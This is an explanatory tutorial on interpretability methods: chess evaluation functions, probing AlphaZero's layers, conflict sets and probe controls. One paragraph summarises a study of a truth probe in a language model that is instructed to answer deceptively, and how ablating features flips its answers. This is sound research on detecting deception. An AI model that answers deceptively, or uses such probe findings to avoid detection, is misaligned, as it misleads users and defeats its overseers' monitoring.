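# How to Find Competing Considerations Inside Trained Models, from Chess Networks to Language Models

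## What it means for a model to weigh competing considerations

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Part of the field deals with choices in which reasons conflict. A chess program can often win a pawn only by leaving its king exposed, and a language model can sometimes answer a question fully only by revealing something private about a third person. A *consideration* is anything that counts for or against an option, such as material or king safety in chess, or helpfulness or privacy in a reply. Researchers look for considerations among the numbers a network computes, estimate how much each one counts, and test whether those numbers affect the choice. Chess is a convenient place to start because players named its considerations long ago, and programmers wrote explicit weights for them decades before anyone trained a strong network to play.

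### Shannon's evaluation function

The formula that Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, wrote down at Bell Telephone Laboratories gives a position P a single score from White's side:

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. K, Q, R, B, N and P are the numbers of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of legal moves a side has, a rough measure of mobility. The king is worth 200 so that losing it outweighs everything else combined. The other piece values are standard, but Shannon described the 0.5 and the 0.1 as rough estimates.

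Suppose White is a pawn down but has eight more legal moves than Black, and Black has one more isolated pawn than White. The missing pawn subtracts 1, the extra moves add 8 × 0.1 = 0.8, and Black's isolated pawn adds 0.5. The total is −1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = +0.3, so by this formula White stands slightly better. Weighing here means multiplying each consideration by its coefficient and adding the results. The coefficients set an *exchange rate*, the amount of one consideration that makes up for losing one unit of another. In this formula, ten legal moves make up for one pawn.

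Suppose White can win the pawn back, but doing so gives up the extra moves and lets Black repair the pawns, which brings the score to 0. A program that picks the higher score declines the pawn. If the weight on mobility is halved to 0.05, the first position's score drops to −0.1, and the same program takes the pawn. Shannon saw that changing the coefficients would change the machine's "style" of play. He also warned that the formula works only in quiet positions (halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead), so the program searches several moves ahead before applying it.

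Engine builders kept to this design for more than half a century. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, which multiplies each of a long list of handcrafted features φ(s) by a weight and adds the results to get a score, φ(s)ᵀw. *Chess* (Cafiero, 2026) reproduces Stockfish's old function for the middle game, which adds up named terms for piece values, pawns, mobility, threats, space, the king and a few more. Anyone could read in the code how the engine traded king safety against material. Version 16.1 removed the handcrafted evaluation, leaving only neural networks to score positions.

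### Layers, activations and heads

A trained network contains no such list of terms. The best-studied example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examines the inside of its chess network. The network's input is a grid of numbers that record where the pieces stand, along with bookkeeping such as castling rights. Twenty *layers* then transform these numbers. Each layer after the first computes a correction from its input, adds it to that input, and passes on the result. The numbers that a layer puts out for a given position are its *activations*, and each layer has 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 of them. Two smaller components take the last layer's activations as input. The *value head* turns them into one number, v, which predicts the result of the game. The *policy head* turns them into a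 probability for each possible next move. The number v plays the same role as Shannon's f(P), but none of the 16,384 activations used to compute it is labelled "mobility".

Self-play training produces all of this from nothing but the rules. As Silver and colleagues describe it, the network starts with random parameters θ and plays against itself. A tree search picks each move by exploring continuations with the network's current estimates, and returns a set of move probabilities π. When the game ends, the rules give a result z: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training then adjusts θ, a little at a time, to reduce the loss

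$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term penalises the value head for mispredicting the result, the second pushes the policy head's probabilities **p** towards the moves that the search preferred, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games, and this cycle continues for 700,000 steps. The loss has no term for material, so if the network learns to compute it, that is because material helps to predict who will win or what the search will choose. The architecture doesn't supply it either. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the same design learned all three games, yet a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well. Any considerations are therefore in the trained parameters, and researchers have to look for them there.

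### Four claims that need separate evidence

"The network weighs king safety against material" can mean at least four things: that king safety is *decodable* from the activations, that the network *uses* it, that it has a measurable *weight* against material, or that the network represents the *conflict* between the two. Evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

Decodability is the easiest to establish. A researcher trains a probe, a small and usually linear model, to predict the consideration from the network's activations. The probe has to succeed on positions it was not trained on, and it has to beat the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. McGrath and colleagues could recover each player's piece count from every layer at every stage of training, but they could also recover it from the input, so this shows only that the input contained the board. The *difference*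 in material became predictable only after training, so the network must have learned to compute something about it. Comparing against the input matters more as engineers add richer features to it. The network in Stockfish 18, for instance, receives features that mark threatened pieces, so finding threats in its first layer would not show that it had learned to detect them. Even if a probe for king safety passes both tests, it may have found only something correlated with king safety.

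To show that a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found activations that affected the output but were hard to decode, and others that were easy to decode but had no effect. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer image model to count shapes, then copied the activations for one shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from one to two, although probes could recover the count only poorly from those activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. The middle-layer result deserves some caution,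 because the probes had roughly 750 training images for activations of 768 numbers each and may have missed information that was there. The final-layer result does not have this weakness, because the probes did recover the count.

Language models show the same gap, but it is less stark. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B when the model is told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The paper splits the model's activations into thousands of component features and ranks them twice, once by how closely they align with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. Removing shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The 27% is a best case. Averaged over five repeats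 with a smaller set, the figures were 10.5%, 5.9% and 1.0%, so the features only on the probe's list also affected answers, though less than the shared ones.

The weight of a consideration is always relative to something else. Measuring how a model weighs king safety against material requires cases where the two vary separately, and a common unit for both. McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output from a set of human concepts, using the coefficients as weights. Material dominated early in training, while king safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late. The inputs to this calculation came from the board rather than the network's activations, so the same method would work on any program that outputs a score. The coefficients therefore describe how AlphaZero's value output varies with king safety, but don't show whether any internal quantity corresponding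 to king safety causes that variation.

The most demanding claim is that a model represents the conflict between considerations, and Shannon's formula does not meet it. The position in the worked example, which has many opposed considerations, scores +0.3. A position in which White has three extra legal moves and everything else is level gets the same score, although it has no opposed considerations. The program therefore treats the two positions alike. It weighs considerations but keeps no record of whether they conflicted.

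Stockfish's recent evaluation code includes a hand-built conflict signal. Its network returns two numbers, one mainly for material and one for position, and the code shrinks the final score as the absolute difference between them grows. With +200 for material and −600 for position, in the engine's internal units, the weighted sum is about −419, and the difference of 800 reduces its size by only a little over 4%. The signal is imperfect because +900 and +100 also differ by 800, even though both favor the same side. To show that a trained network has learned a conflict signal, a researcher would need to find a quantity that tracks the opposition between considerations, not just the size of each, and then show that changing it changes what the network does.

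### Three ways to encode a trade-off

Suppose a network does use both material and position. It could combine them in several ways, and these predict different experimental results.

The simplest way for a model to weigh considerations is to compute them separately and add them late. Stockfish's network is designed this way. Sobczyk (2021), in *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*, added a display of the network's material and positional scores and ran it on a sample position in which Black is a pawn ahead. The output, archived by the site NextChessMove, gives Black +0.57 for material and −2.12 for position, a total of −1.54. The old handcrafted function, which the engine still carried at the time, also counted the extra pawn in Black's favour, but it rated Black better overall by a full pawn.

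If a network learned to score material and position separately and add the results, even though nobody designed it to, probes should recover each consideration separately right up to the last layers. Raising the material component by a fixed amount should change the total score by about the same amount whatever the position component is. AlphaZero's score, v, has to stay between −1 and +1, so this test works best away from those extremes. Ablating one component (switching it off) should leave the effect of the other intact.

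Alternatively, the network could merge everything into a single score. Past a certain layer, a probe for material would then do no better than a guess based on the overall evaluation. An intervention at that depth could make the whole position look better or worse, but could not make material count for more. There is a hint of this in AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance were most decodable in early layers and much less so later on. They suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or re-encodes it in a form that a linear probe cannot pick up. Only the first explanation would be a merger. A simpler measure, the difference in piece count, became more decodable with depth, which is evidence against a complete merger. The answer can also depend on the layer, since a network can keep two considerations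 separate in layer 5 and have merged them by layer 18.

The remaining possibility is *context-dependent switching*, in which the weights change with the situation. Shannon expected to need this because an exposed king is a weakness only until the endgame, and he recommended different programs for different phases of play. Stockfish has a version of it built in. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, its network gained eight output sub-networks, and the number of pieces on the board determines which one applies. Sobczyk's position has 25 pieces, which selects the seventh. The display also shows what the other seven would have returned. Six put Black behind, by between 0.43 and 1.60. The eighth, for boards with 29 pieces or more, values Black's material at +3.38 and puts Black ahead by 1.37. The engine never uses that sub-network with so few pieces, so its output isn't a competing evaluation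 of the position, but it shows how much the balance can shift when only the selection changes.

When a network switches between weightings depending on context, a weight estimated in one kind of position should fail in another, and the same intervention should have a large effect in some positions and none in others. If king safety has a weight of 1 in half the test positions and 0 in the rest, a single estimate over all of them comes out near 0.5, which is wrong for every position. An experimenter can test for switching by changing whatever marks the context, leaving the considerations alone, and checking whether their relative weight shifts. A network can also combine switching with other designs, as Stockfish does when it switches between sub-networks and then adds two components.

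### Means and ends

AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game, so material and position matter only as means to winning. A pawn and ten extra legal moves are each worth whatever they add to the expected result. The question of how much mobility makes up for a pawn in a given position therefore has an answer, even when nobody can calculate it. Honesty and helpfulness may be different, because someone can value each in a reply for its own sake rather than as a means to a shared goal.

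## Choosing the considerations and building cases where they conflict

Before anyone can look for king safety in a network, they have to decide how much of it each position contains. McGrath and colleagues treat a *concept* as a function that takes the network's input and returns a number:

$$c:\mathbb{R}^{d_0}\to\mathbb{R}$$

Here d₀ is the number of values in the input. The simplest concepts return 1 or 0, such as whether the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. Others return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a score with decimals. A concept depends only on the board, so the same definitions work for other networks. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* applies the AlphaZero study's method to open-source chess models.

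### Stockfish 8's sub-scores

Chess programmers had already written many of the functions that the study needed. Stockfish 8 makes the separate parts of its handcrafted evaluation available. McGrath and colleagues chose this version because a book on AlphaZero's play had already compared the two programs at length. These are the main sub-scores:

| Sub-score | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Material | The values of the pieces, which change with the phase of the game |
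| Imbalance | Combinations of pieces, such as a bonus for two bishops against a bishop and a knight |
| Mobility | The number of squares that the pieces attack |
| King safety | The number and type of pieces attacking squares around the king, and the shelter its pawns give |
| Threats | Dangers to pieces, such as an undefended piece or a pawn that can safely advance to attack a bigger one |
| Passed pawns | Pawns that no enemy pawn can stop, with a bonus that grows as they near promotion |
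| Space | Safe squares for knights and bishops in a side's own half of the centre |
| Total | Everything above, plus separate ratings for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens |

For many of these, Stockfish computes a score for White, a score for Black and the difference. It also scores the position once by middle-game rules and once by endgame rules, then blends the results according to how far the game has progressed. If White's king safety is −1.2 by middle-game rules and −0.2 by endgame rules, a position halfway between the two phases gets −0.7. The combinations give 93 concepts in total. AlphaZero's input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the study relabelled White and Black as "mine" and "opponent".

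The sub-scores contain more judgement than their names suggest. *Giraffe* (2015) describes the Stockfish of that year, in which a square doesn't count towards a piece's mobility if a less valuable enemy piece controls it. For example, a queen gets no credit for a square guarded by an enemy knight. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) lists the thirteen terms of a later handcrafted version, and every one has a weight of 1.0 because the weighting is already built into the terms. A king-safety score of −0.7 therefore records how much Stockfish's programmers thought an exposed king weakens a position, which is not quite the same as how exposed the king is.

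McGrath and colleagues added 116 concepts of their own, most of them narrower and more factual. They include forks, pins, doubled pawns, the number of squares around the enemy king that a side attacks, and a plain material count using Shannon's piece values. One group records whether the next move in the actual game was a capture on a certain square. This group doesn't fit the definition of a concept, because it depends on what a human player chose to do as well as on the board.

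It also helps to include a concept that shouldn't matter. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) made up the concept of having exactly five pawns on dark squares, which they expected to be irrelevant to who is winning. If a method indicates that a network relies heavily on this concept, the method is probably wrong.

### The positions and where they come from

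McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from the archive of ChessBase, a company that sells databases of human games. They computed the concepts and AlphaZero's activations for every position in these games and removed duplicates. For each concept with a range of values, they then sampled 100,000 positions for training probes, 30,000 for tuning them and another 30,000 for testing.

If only 2% of positions contain a certain fork, a probe that always outputs "no" is right 98% of the time. The datasets for yes/no concepts therefore had equal numbers of positive and negative examples. This limited the data for some rare concepts, and the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

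The positions are split into training and test sets by position, not by game. Since the 160,000 positions come from 100,000 games, many must share a game with another, and some of these pairs will be divided between the two sets. A test position can therefore closely resemble a training position without being a duplicate.

The study used positions from human games, even though AlphaZero never trained on any, so that the network could be compared at many stages of training on the same set of positions. If each stage had supplied its own games, the positions would have changed along with the network, and either change could have raised the probe score.

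A sample of human games may miss some of what AlphaZero computes. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) took 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's, and counted the independent directions in which the inputs and the network's activations varied. The inputs varied in nearly the same number of directions, 730 for the human games and 728 for AlphaZero's. By layer 19, the activations varied in 7,857 directions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, so at least 412 of the directions in AlphaZero's games are missing from the human sample. This is only a rough guide to how many concepts are missing, because weak and strong directions count equally.

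Self-play is the obvious alternative to archives of human games, and sometimes the only option. Hammersborg and Strümke (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts*, studied chess on 4 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards, for which no such archive exists. They had many versions of their networks play each other, with random noise in the moves, until they had 250,000 positive and 250,000 negative examples of each concept. Mixing versions keeps the positions from being biased toward the version under study.

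### The trap of correlated considerations

The main problem is that considerations tend to rise and fall together, and adding more positions of the same kind won't solve it. A side that is ahead in material usually faces fewer enemy pieces, so there are fewer attackers near its king.

Suppose that material and king safety have a correlation of 0.6 in a collection of games. The best linear guess at king safety from material alone then has an r² of 0.6² = 0.36. The usual score for such a guess, r² is the share of the variation that it explains, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean. So a network could compute material perfectly, ignore kings altogether, and still allow a probe to score 0.36 on king safety.

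The standard checks don't rule out this problem. Testing on new positions from the same games doesn't help because they contain the same correlation, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison with the raw board doesn't rule it out either. A king-safety score that merely reflected the material difference would still improve with training, as the score for material did, and would look like something the network had learned. They also trained probes to predict random numbers, but this doesn't test for the problem because random numbers don't correlate with material.

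Controlled experiments show the same effect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a representation that lacks the probed concept but contains another feature. When the two were uncorrelated in the data, the probe was right about 50% of the time, which is chance. Its accuracy rose as the correlation increased, although the concept was still absent. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that ordinary probes often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

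The remedy is a *conflict set*, a collection of test cases in which the two considerations point in opposite directions. Take the guess 0.6m, which suited the original games, and apply it to positions where the correlation between material and king safety is ρ instead. If the means and spreads stay the same, its score is

$$r^2 = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[(k-0.6m)^2\big] = 1.2\rho - 0.36.$$

| Test positions | Correlation ρ | r² of a readout of material | r² of a perfect readout of king safety |
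|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0 | −0.36 | 1 |
| Conflict set | −0.6 | −1.08 | 1 |

A negative r² means the guesses are worse than always guessing the mean. In positions where m and k have opposite signs, the material readout gets the sign of king safety wrong every time. Real probes can fall anywhere in between, since a probe trained on ordinary games may pick up a mix of king safety and material.

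### Building a conflict set in chess

The easiest approach is to search an archive for positions where one side is well ahead in material and well behind in king safety, but there won't be many. If the two scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, both will be at least one standard deviation from the mean in opposite directions in about one position in 290. They will be that far from the mean in the same direction in about one in seven. A test set of 30,000 positions would therefore contain about 100 conflicts, and an accuracy of 80% measured on 100 positions has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

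Some of these cases will be false alarms from the middle of an exchange. We can filter them out by excluding any position in which the next move is a capture, as *DeepChess* (David, Netanyahu and Wolf, 2017) did when training a network to compare pairs of positions.

Sacrifices are a richer source, because a player who gives up a piece for an attack has created the conflict on purpose. An engine can check whether the sacrifice is sound, meaning that the attack is worth the piece. Few sacrifices meet a high standard. *Karpov's Queen Sacrifices and AI* (2021) lists 16 queen sacrifices by the former world champion Anatoly Karpov, over 90% of them the best move according to Stockfish 14. Puzzle collections have many more sacrifices, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses puzzles as ready-made conflict cases. A set of only sound sacrifices would be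 biased, because a network that always preferred attack to material would get every one right, so the set should also include tempting sacrifices that fail.

Gambits, in which a player offers a pawn early to bring pieces into play faster, set material against development. Stockfish 8 has no sub-score for development, so mobility and space have to stand in for it. These conflicts are milder than a queen sacrifice and closer to ordinary play, but they can still change a network's choice. David and colleagues found that DeepChess often preferred a position with one or two fewer pawns if it offered other advantages.

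Researchers get the cleanest conflicts by constructing them. David and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions by hand, one with a given feature and one without it. The features covered piece values, king safety, mobility and several pawn weaknesses. To separate material from king safety, a researcher could remove a pawn far from both kings, which changes material but not the king's shelter, or advance a pawn in front of the king, which changes the shelter but not material. Making neither change, only one, or both gives four versions of each position, across which material and king safety vary independently.

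Almost every change on a chessboard affects more than one thing. The advanced pawn may also open a diagonal for a bishop, so the researcher has to recompute the other sub-scores and discard pairs in which they changed a lot. Some considerations can't be separated. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its own king. Moving it out of danger would leave the king in check, so nobody can change whether the queen is capturable and keep everything else fixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that data changing one concept at a time gives better evidence about causes but is more specialised than the data probes normally need.

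Unusual positions also make probe results harder to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested a chess network on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting places of the pieces. Strong players labelled 40 positions for each of six strategic themes. The accuracy of probes trained on standard chess to detect knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% on the Chess960 positions. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. But the network plays Chess960 far worse than standard chess, so the drop could simply mean that unfamiliar positions disrupt its computations, or that the probes don't transfer to them.

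A model may also score badly on a conflict set because the positions are strange rather than because the considerations conflict. The best safeguard is a comparison set of equally strange positions without a conflict. The four-version design includes one, because material and king safety favour the same side in two of the four versions.

### When the label is a matter of opinion

Low scores can also come from the labels. Stockfish's threats score depends on both which threats exist and how serious each one is, and a network may detect every threat but weight them differently than Stockfish does.

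Suppose there are only two kinds of threat, A and B, which vary independently and by the same amount. Stockfish scores them as 0.5A + 0.2B, while a network computes 0.2A + 0.5B. The correlation between these totals is 0.2/0.29, or about 0.69, so a probe given only the network's total predicts Stockfish's with an r² of about 0.48. The r² is well below 1 even though the network accounts for both threats, because it gives more weight to B while Stockfish gives more to A.

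But if A and B are still separately available at that layer, a linear probe can recombine them with Stockfish's weights and score 1. Disagreement lowers the score only where the network has already merged the threats, or where the probe cannot pick them up individually. McGrath and colleagues raise both possibilities for AlphaZero, where the threats score was relatively hard to decode. More specific concepts, such as whether the opponent's queen can be captured, were much easier to decode, so AlphaZero was computing at least some threats.

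The largest errors can show what a disagreement is about. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where a probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In all 12 where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for this, because its search plays out the capture before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has more need to account for the capture. The probe was wrong only in the sense that Stockfish handles the capture in its search instead of its evaluation.

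Stockfish 8's measure of king safety is also open to dispute. Pálsson and Björnsson found that the neural network in a later Stockfish evaluated king safety differently from the handcrafted function in the same program. If the label marks a king as exposed but the network being studied rates it as safe, that position presents no conflict for the network, and its choice there doesn't show how it would resolve one. Researchers can reduce this risk by selecting positions using simple counts, such as the number of pieces on the board and attacked squares around the king, and by checking whether a second engine agrees. People who write conflict prompts for language models have no such counts to use.

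## Training a probe and checking what it shows

Once every position has a label for king safety, a researcher can measure how well a network's activations predict that label. McGrath and colleagues used this method on AlphaZero in a study released in 2021 and published in the journal PNAS in 2022. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) counts the study among the first papers in chess interpretability, and much of the later work on game networks copies its procedure or starts from its results.

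### Fitting the probe

The training run for this study lasted one million steps, and McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network along the way. They fed the labelled positions to each copy and recorded the 16,384 activations of every layer, 256 for each square of the board. For one concept, one layer and one saved copy, they then trained a linear probe

$$g(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b,$$

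where **z** is the list of activations, **w** holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. For yes/no concepts, the result also passes through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns it into a probability. The network's own parameters stay fixed throughout. Training adjusts only **w** and b, to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(g(\mathbf{z}_n)-c_n\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1+\lambda|b|.$$

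The first term is the average squared error over the N training positions, where cₙ is the label of position n. The second is an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty drives most weights to exactly zero, so the probe uses only a small part of the layer. That guards against overfitting, a real danger with 16,384 weights and 100,000 positions. McGrath and colleagues chose λ separately for each probe, from three values for numerical concepts and two for yes/no concepts, picking the one that worked best on positions set aside for tuning.

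The score comes from a further 30,000 positions that played no part in the fitting:

$$r^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_m \big(c_m-g(\mathbf{z}_m)\big)^2}{\sum_m \big(c_m-\bar{c}\big)^2},$$

where c̄ is the average label. An r² of 0.75 means that the probe's typical error is half the standard deviation of the labels (the square root of 0.25), which is informative but far from exact. For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90% scores 0.8.

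A weak probe is useful because a powerful enough one could learn to compute Stockfish's king-safety score from the raw input, and we would learn nothing about AlphaZero from its success. This is possible because the board completely determines the score, which Stockfish's own code computes without error. A layer can't add information that the input lacks, but it can lose information or make it easier to extract. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an encrypted image, which contains everything in the original but is much harder to use. If a linear probe fails on the input and succeeds on layer 10, the layers in between must have done some of the computation.

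### What, when and where

Each concept has a grid of scores, one for each layer at each training step. McGrath and colleagues plot these grids as surfaces and call them *what-when-where plots*, because they show what the network computes, when in training it starts to do so, and where in the network the result appears. The scores at layer 0, which is the raw input, and at step 0, before any training, serve as baselines.

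Stockfish's total score is hard to decode for the first 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe on the tenth layer reaches an r² above 0.75, and r² levels off at around 128,000 steps. Probe scores for many other concepts follow a similar pattern, staying low until about 32,000 steps. After that, they rise steeply with depth and then flatten, usually after the tenth layer. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the later layers either select moves or compute features that are not on the researchers' list of concepts. A second training run, started from different random parameters, gave much the same plots.

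The games support this timing. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the paper, studied matches between saved copies before he had seen the other results. The copy from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik put down to a better grasp of material. The copy from step 64,000 then beat the 32,000 copy 79 times, with 20 draws and one loss. He thought the main difference there was in king safety, especially in unbalanced positions. He had only four copies to compare, so his judgements can't date the changes precisely, but he based them on the play alone, and the changes he described fall in the same period as the rise in probe scores.

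Some concepts take many layers to compute. A probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move keeps improving through the whole network, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search. Part of any gradual improvement occurs because each step in a layer combines information only from neighbouring squares. Early layers can detect an attack on a queen from nearby, but only later layers can detect an attack by a bishop from across the board.

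Other concepts never become decodable, and a disproportionate share of them involve pawns. The penalty might be the cause. Suppose the network marks a capturable queen with a positive number on the queen's square. A complete readout needs a weight for each of the 64 squares, but the penalty may leave weights only on the squares where queens most often get captured. The probe would then miss capturable queens on other squares, even though the network has marked them. Concepts about pawns would be affected more, because a side has up to eight pawns and the probe needs information from many squares.

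Later studies have extended the method to open-source networks. *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents* reports similar results from large chess models, so the findings don't rest on AlphaZero alone. Sandmann and colleagues track Stockfish's sub-scores through the layers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* instead searches AlphaZero for concepts that players have not named.

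### Why some considerations fade in the later layers

The most puzzling plots show that Stockfish's threats, imbalance and material scores become harder to recover from the later layers, while the plain difference in piece count does not. The material score here is the middle-game version, which the 2021 paper labels "piece count difference" although it also includes terms that depend on the position. So the later layers still contain a material balance, but it differs from Stockfish's.

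The network may discard these scores after using them, merge them into a combined evaluation, or re-encode them non-linearly, and the explanation may differ among the three scores.

The best explanation for imbalance is that the network discards it. By the last layer, a probe can't recover it at all, and it contributes almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues predict AlphaZero's value output from human concepts. The network may use imbalance to compute something else, or the early layers may make it decodable only as a by-product that no later layer uses.

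Threats are different, because the threats score does help to predict the value output, so something like it must reach the value head. That head is very simple. It combines the 256 numbers on each square, sets negative results to zero, takes a weighted sum over the board, and squashes the sum into the range from −1 to +1. It has little capacity to unpack a complicated code, so if threats entered the value head as a separate item, a linear probe on the last layer should find them fairly easily. A merger is therefore the more natural explanation for threats. If it is correct, a probe on late layers should recover threats only to the extent that they correlate with the overall evaluation. A correlation of 0.5, for example, would give an r² of 0.25.

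Re-encoding is possible. Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then rebuild it. The rebuilt positions were 99.7% accurate, so the 32 numbers must have contained nearly all the information. But as training went on, a linear probe on those numbers got worse at telling whether White had a queen, while a probe with two hidden layers followed the true trend more closely. A linear probe's score can therefore fall even when the information is still there. However, this network had to compress its input heavily. AlphaZero has 16,384 activations in every layer, more than twice the 7,616 numbers in its input, so it has much less need to compress. The L1 penalty is a simpler possible explanation. If the network spreads the threats score over more activations in later layers, the penalty will lower the probe's accuracy even though the score is still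 encoded linearly.

The obvious experiment is to repeat the late-layer probes with a lighter penalty and then with a small non-linear network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar check on small sequence models. In one case, a linear probe reached an accuracy of only 0.560 and a probe with a hidden layer reached 0.525, so the score was not low because the probe was linear.

Lomasov and colleagues found a fall in probe accuracy that looks much like AlphaZero's in a chess network of a different design, an 18-layer transformer that picks moves without search. With their best method, accuracy on six strategic themes was around 80–85% in layers 2 to 5 and dropped to 50–65% by layer 15 (guessing would give 50%). A neural probe that used the activations for the whole position also became less accurate, but this is weak evidence against re-encoding. That probe had about 80,000 inputs, while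 the labelled collection of standard chess positions contains only 1,500 examples, and it did worse than the simple probes even in the early layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the late layers as "alien", but the results are equally compatible with the network having finished processing the themes by then and using the late layers to choose a move.

### Learning from the probe's mistakes

An r² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation unexplained, and some of it follows a pattern. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's total score at layer 10 of the fully trained network. They took the 0.05% of test positions with the highest squared error, about 15 out of 30,000. In all 12 where the probe overrated White, White could capture Black's queen.

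This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even if White could take the queen in half of all positions, which is far more often than in real games, the chance of finding this in 12 out of 12 positions would be about 1 in 4,000. This was also the first combination of concept, layer and training step that the researchers tried, so they did not search for a striking case. When they mapped the layer's activations in two dimensions, the outliers lay close together, so the network represents these positions similarly.

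The activations that best predict Stockfish's score evidently also respond to the chance of winning a queen, which Stockfish leaves to its search. A probe's errors can therefore reveal information in the network that the label lacks. McGrath and colleagues warn that this case is probably exceptional and that many errors will be failures of the probe. The method also works best for labels that involve judgement, because an error about a plain fact, such as whether a file is open, doesn't show that the network evaluates the position differently.

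### Four controls and what each rules out

*Regression from the raw input* guards against crediting the network with something that the board encoding already provides, such as each player's piece count.

*Regression from an untrained network* addresses the problem that even random layers mix the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which may happen to be useful to a probe. Hammersborg and Strümke found that probes could detect a material advantage and a threat of checkmate on their 6 × 6 board before the network had played any training games. They attribute this to the network's size and its skip connections, which carry each layer's input forward to the next. In their smaller 4 × 5 network, which had no skip connections, probes detected neither concept at the start. A high score after training therefore means little until one subtracts the score from before training.

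*Random targets* are a limited control because no probe, however powerful, can predict random numbers for positions it has never seen. McGrath and colleagues' probes for random numbers therefore scored zero everywhere. This control can reveal a mistake in the procedure, such as test positions leaking into the training set, but not how much of a real score is due to the probe's own learning.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced *selectivity*, which compares a probe's accuracy with what it can achieve by memorising labels. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained probes to predict it. Because most words in the test set also occur in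 the training set, a probe can learn these random labels, but only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Layer of ELMo | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

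The two probes on layer 1 are almost equally accurate on the real labels, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The comparison between layers matters even more for what-when-where plots. Layer 1 gives higher accuracy but layer 2 gives higher selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that words may just be easier to identify from layer 1. A small difference in raw score between two layers of a chess network could have a similar cause. A chess version of the control might assign a random number to each pair of king squares, since the same pair recurs in many games.

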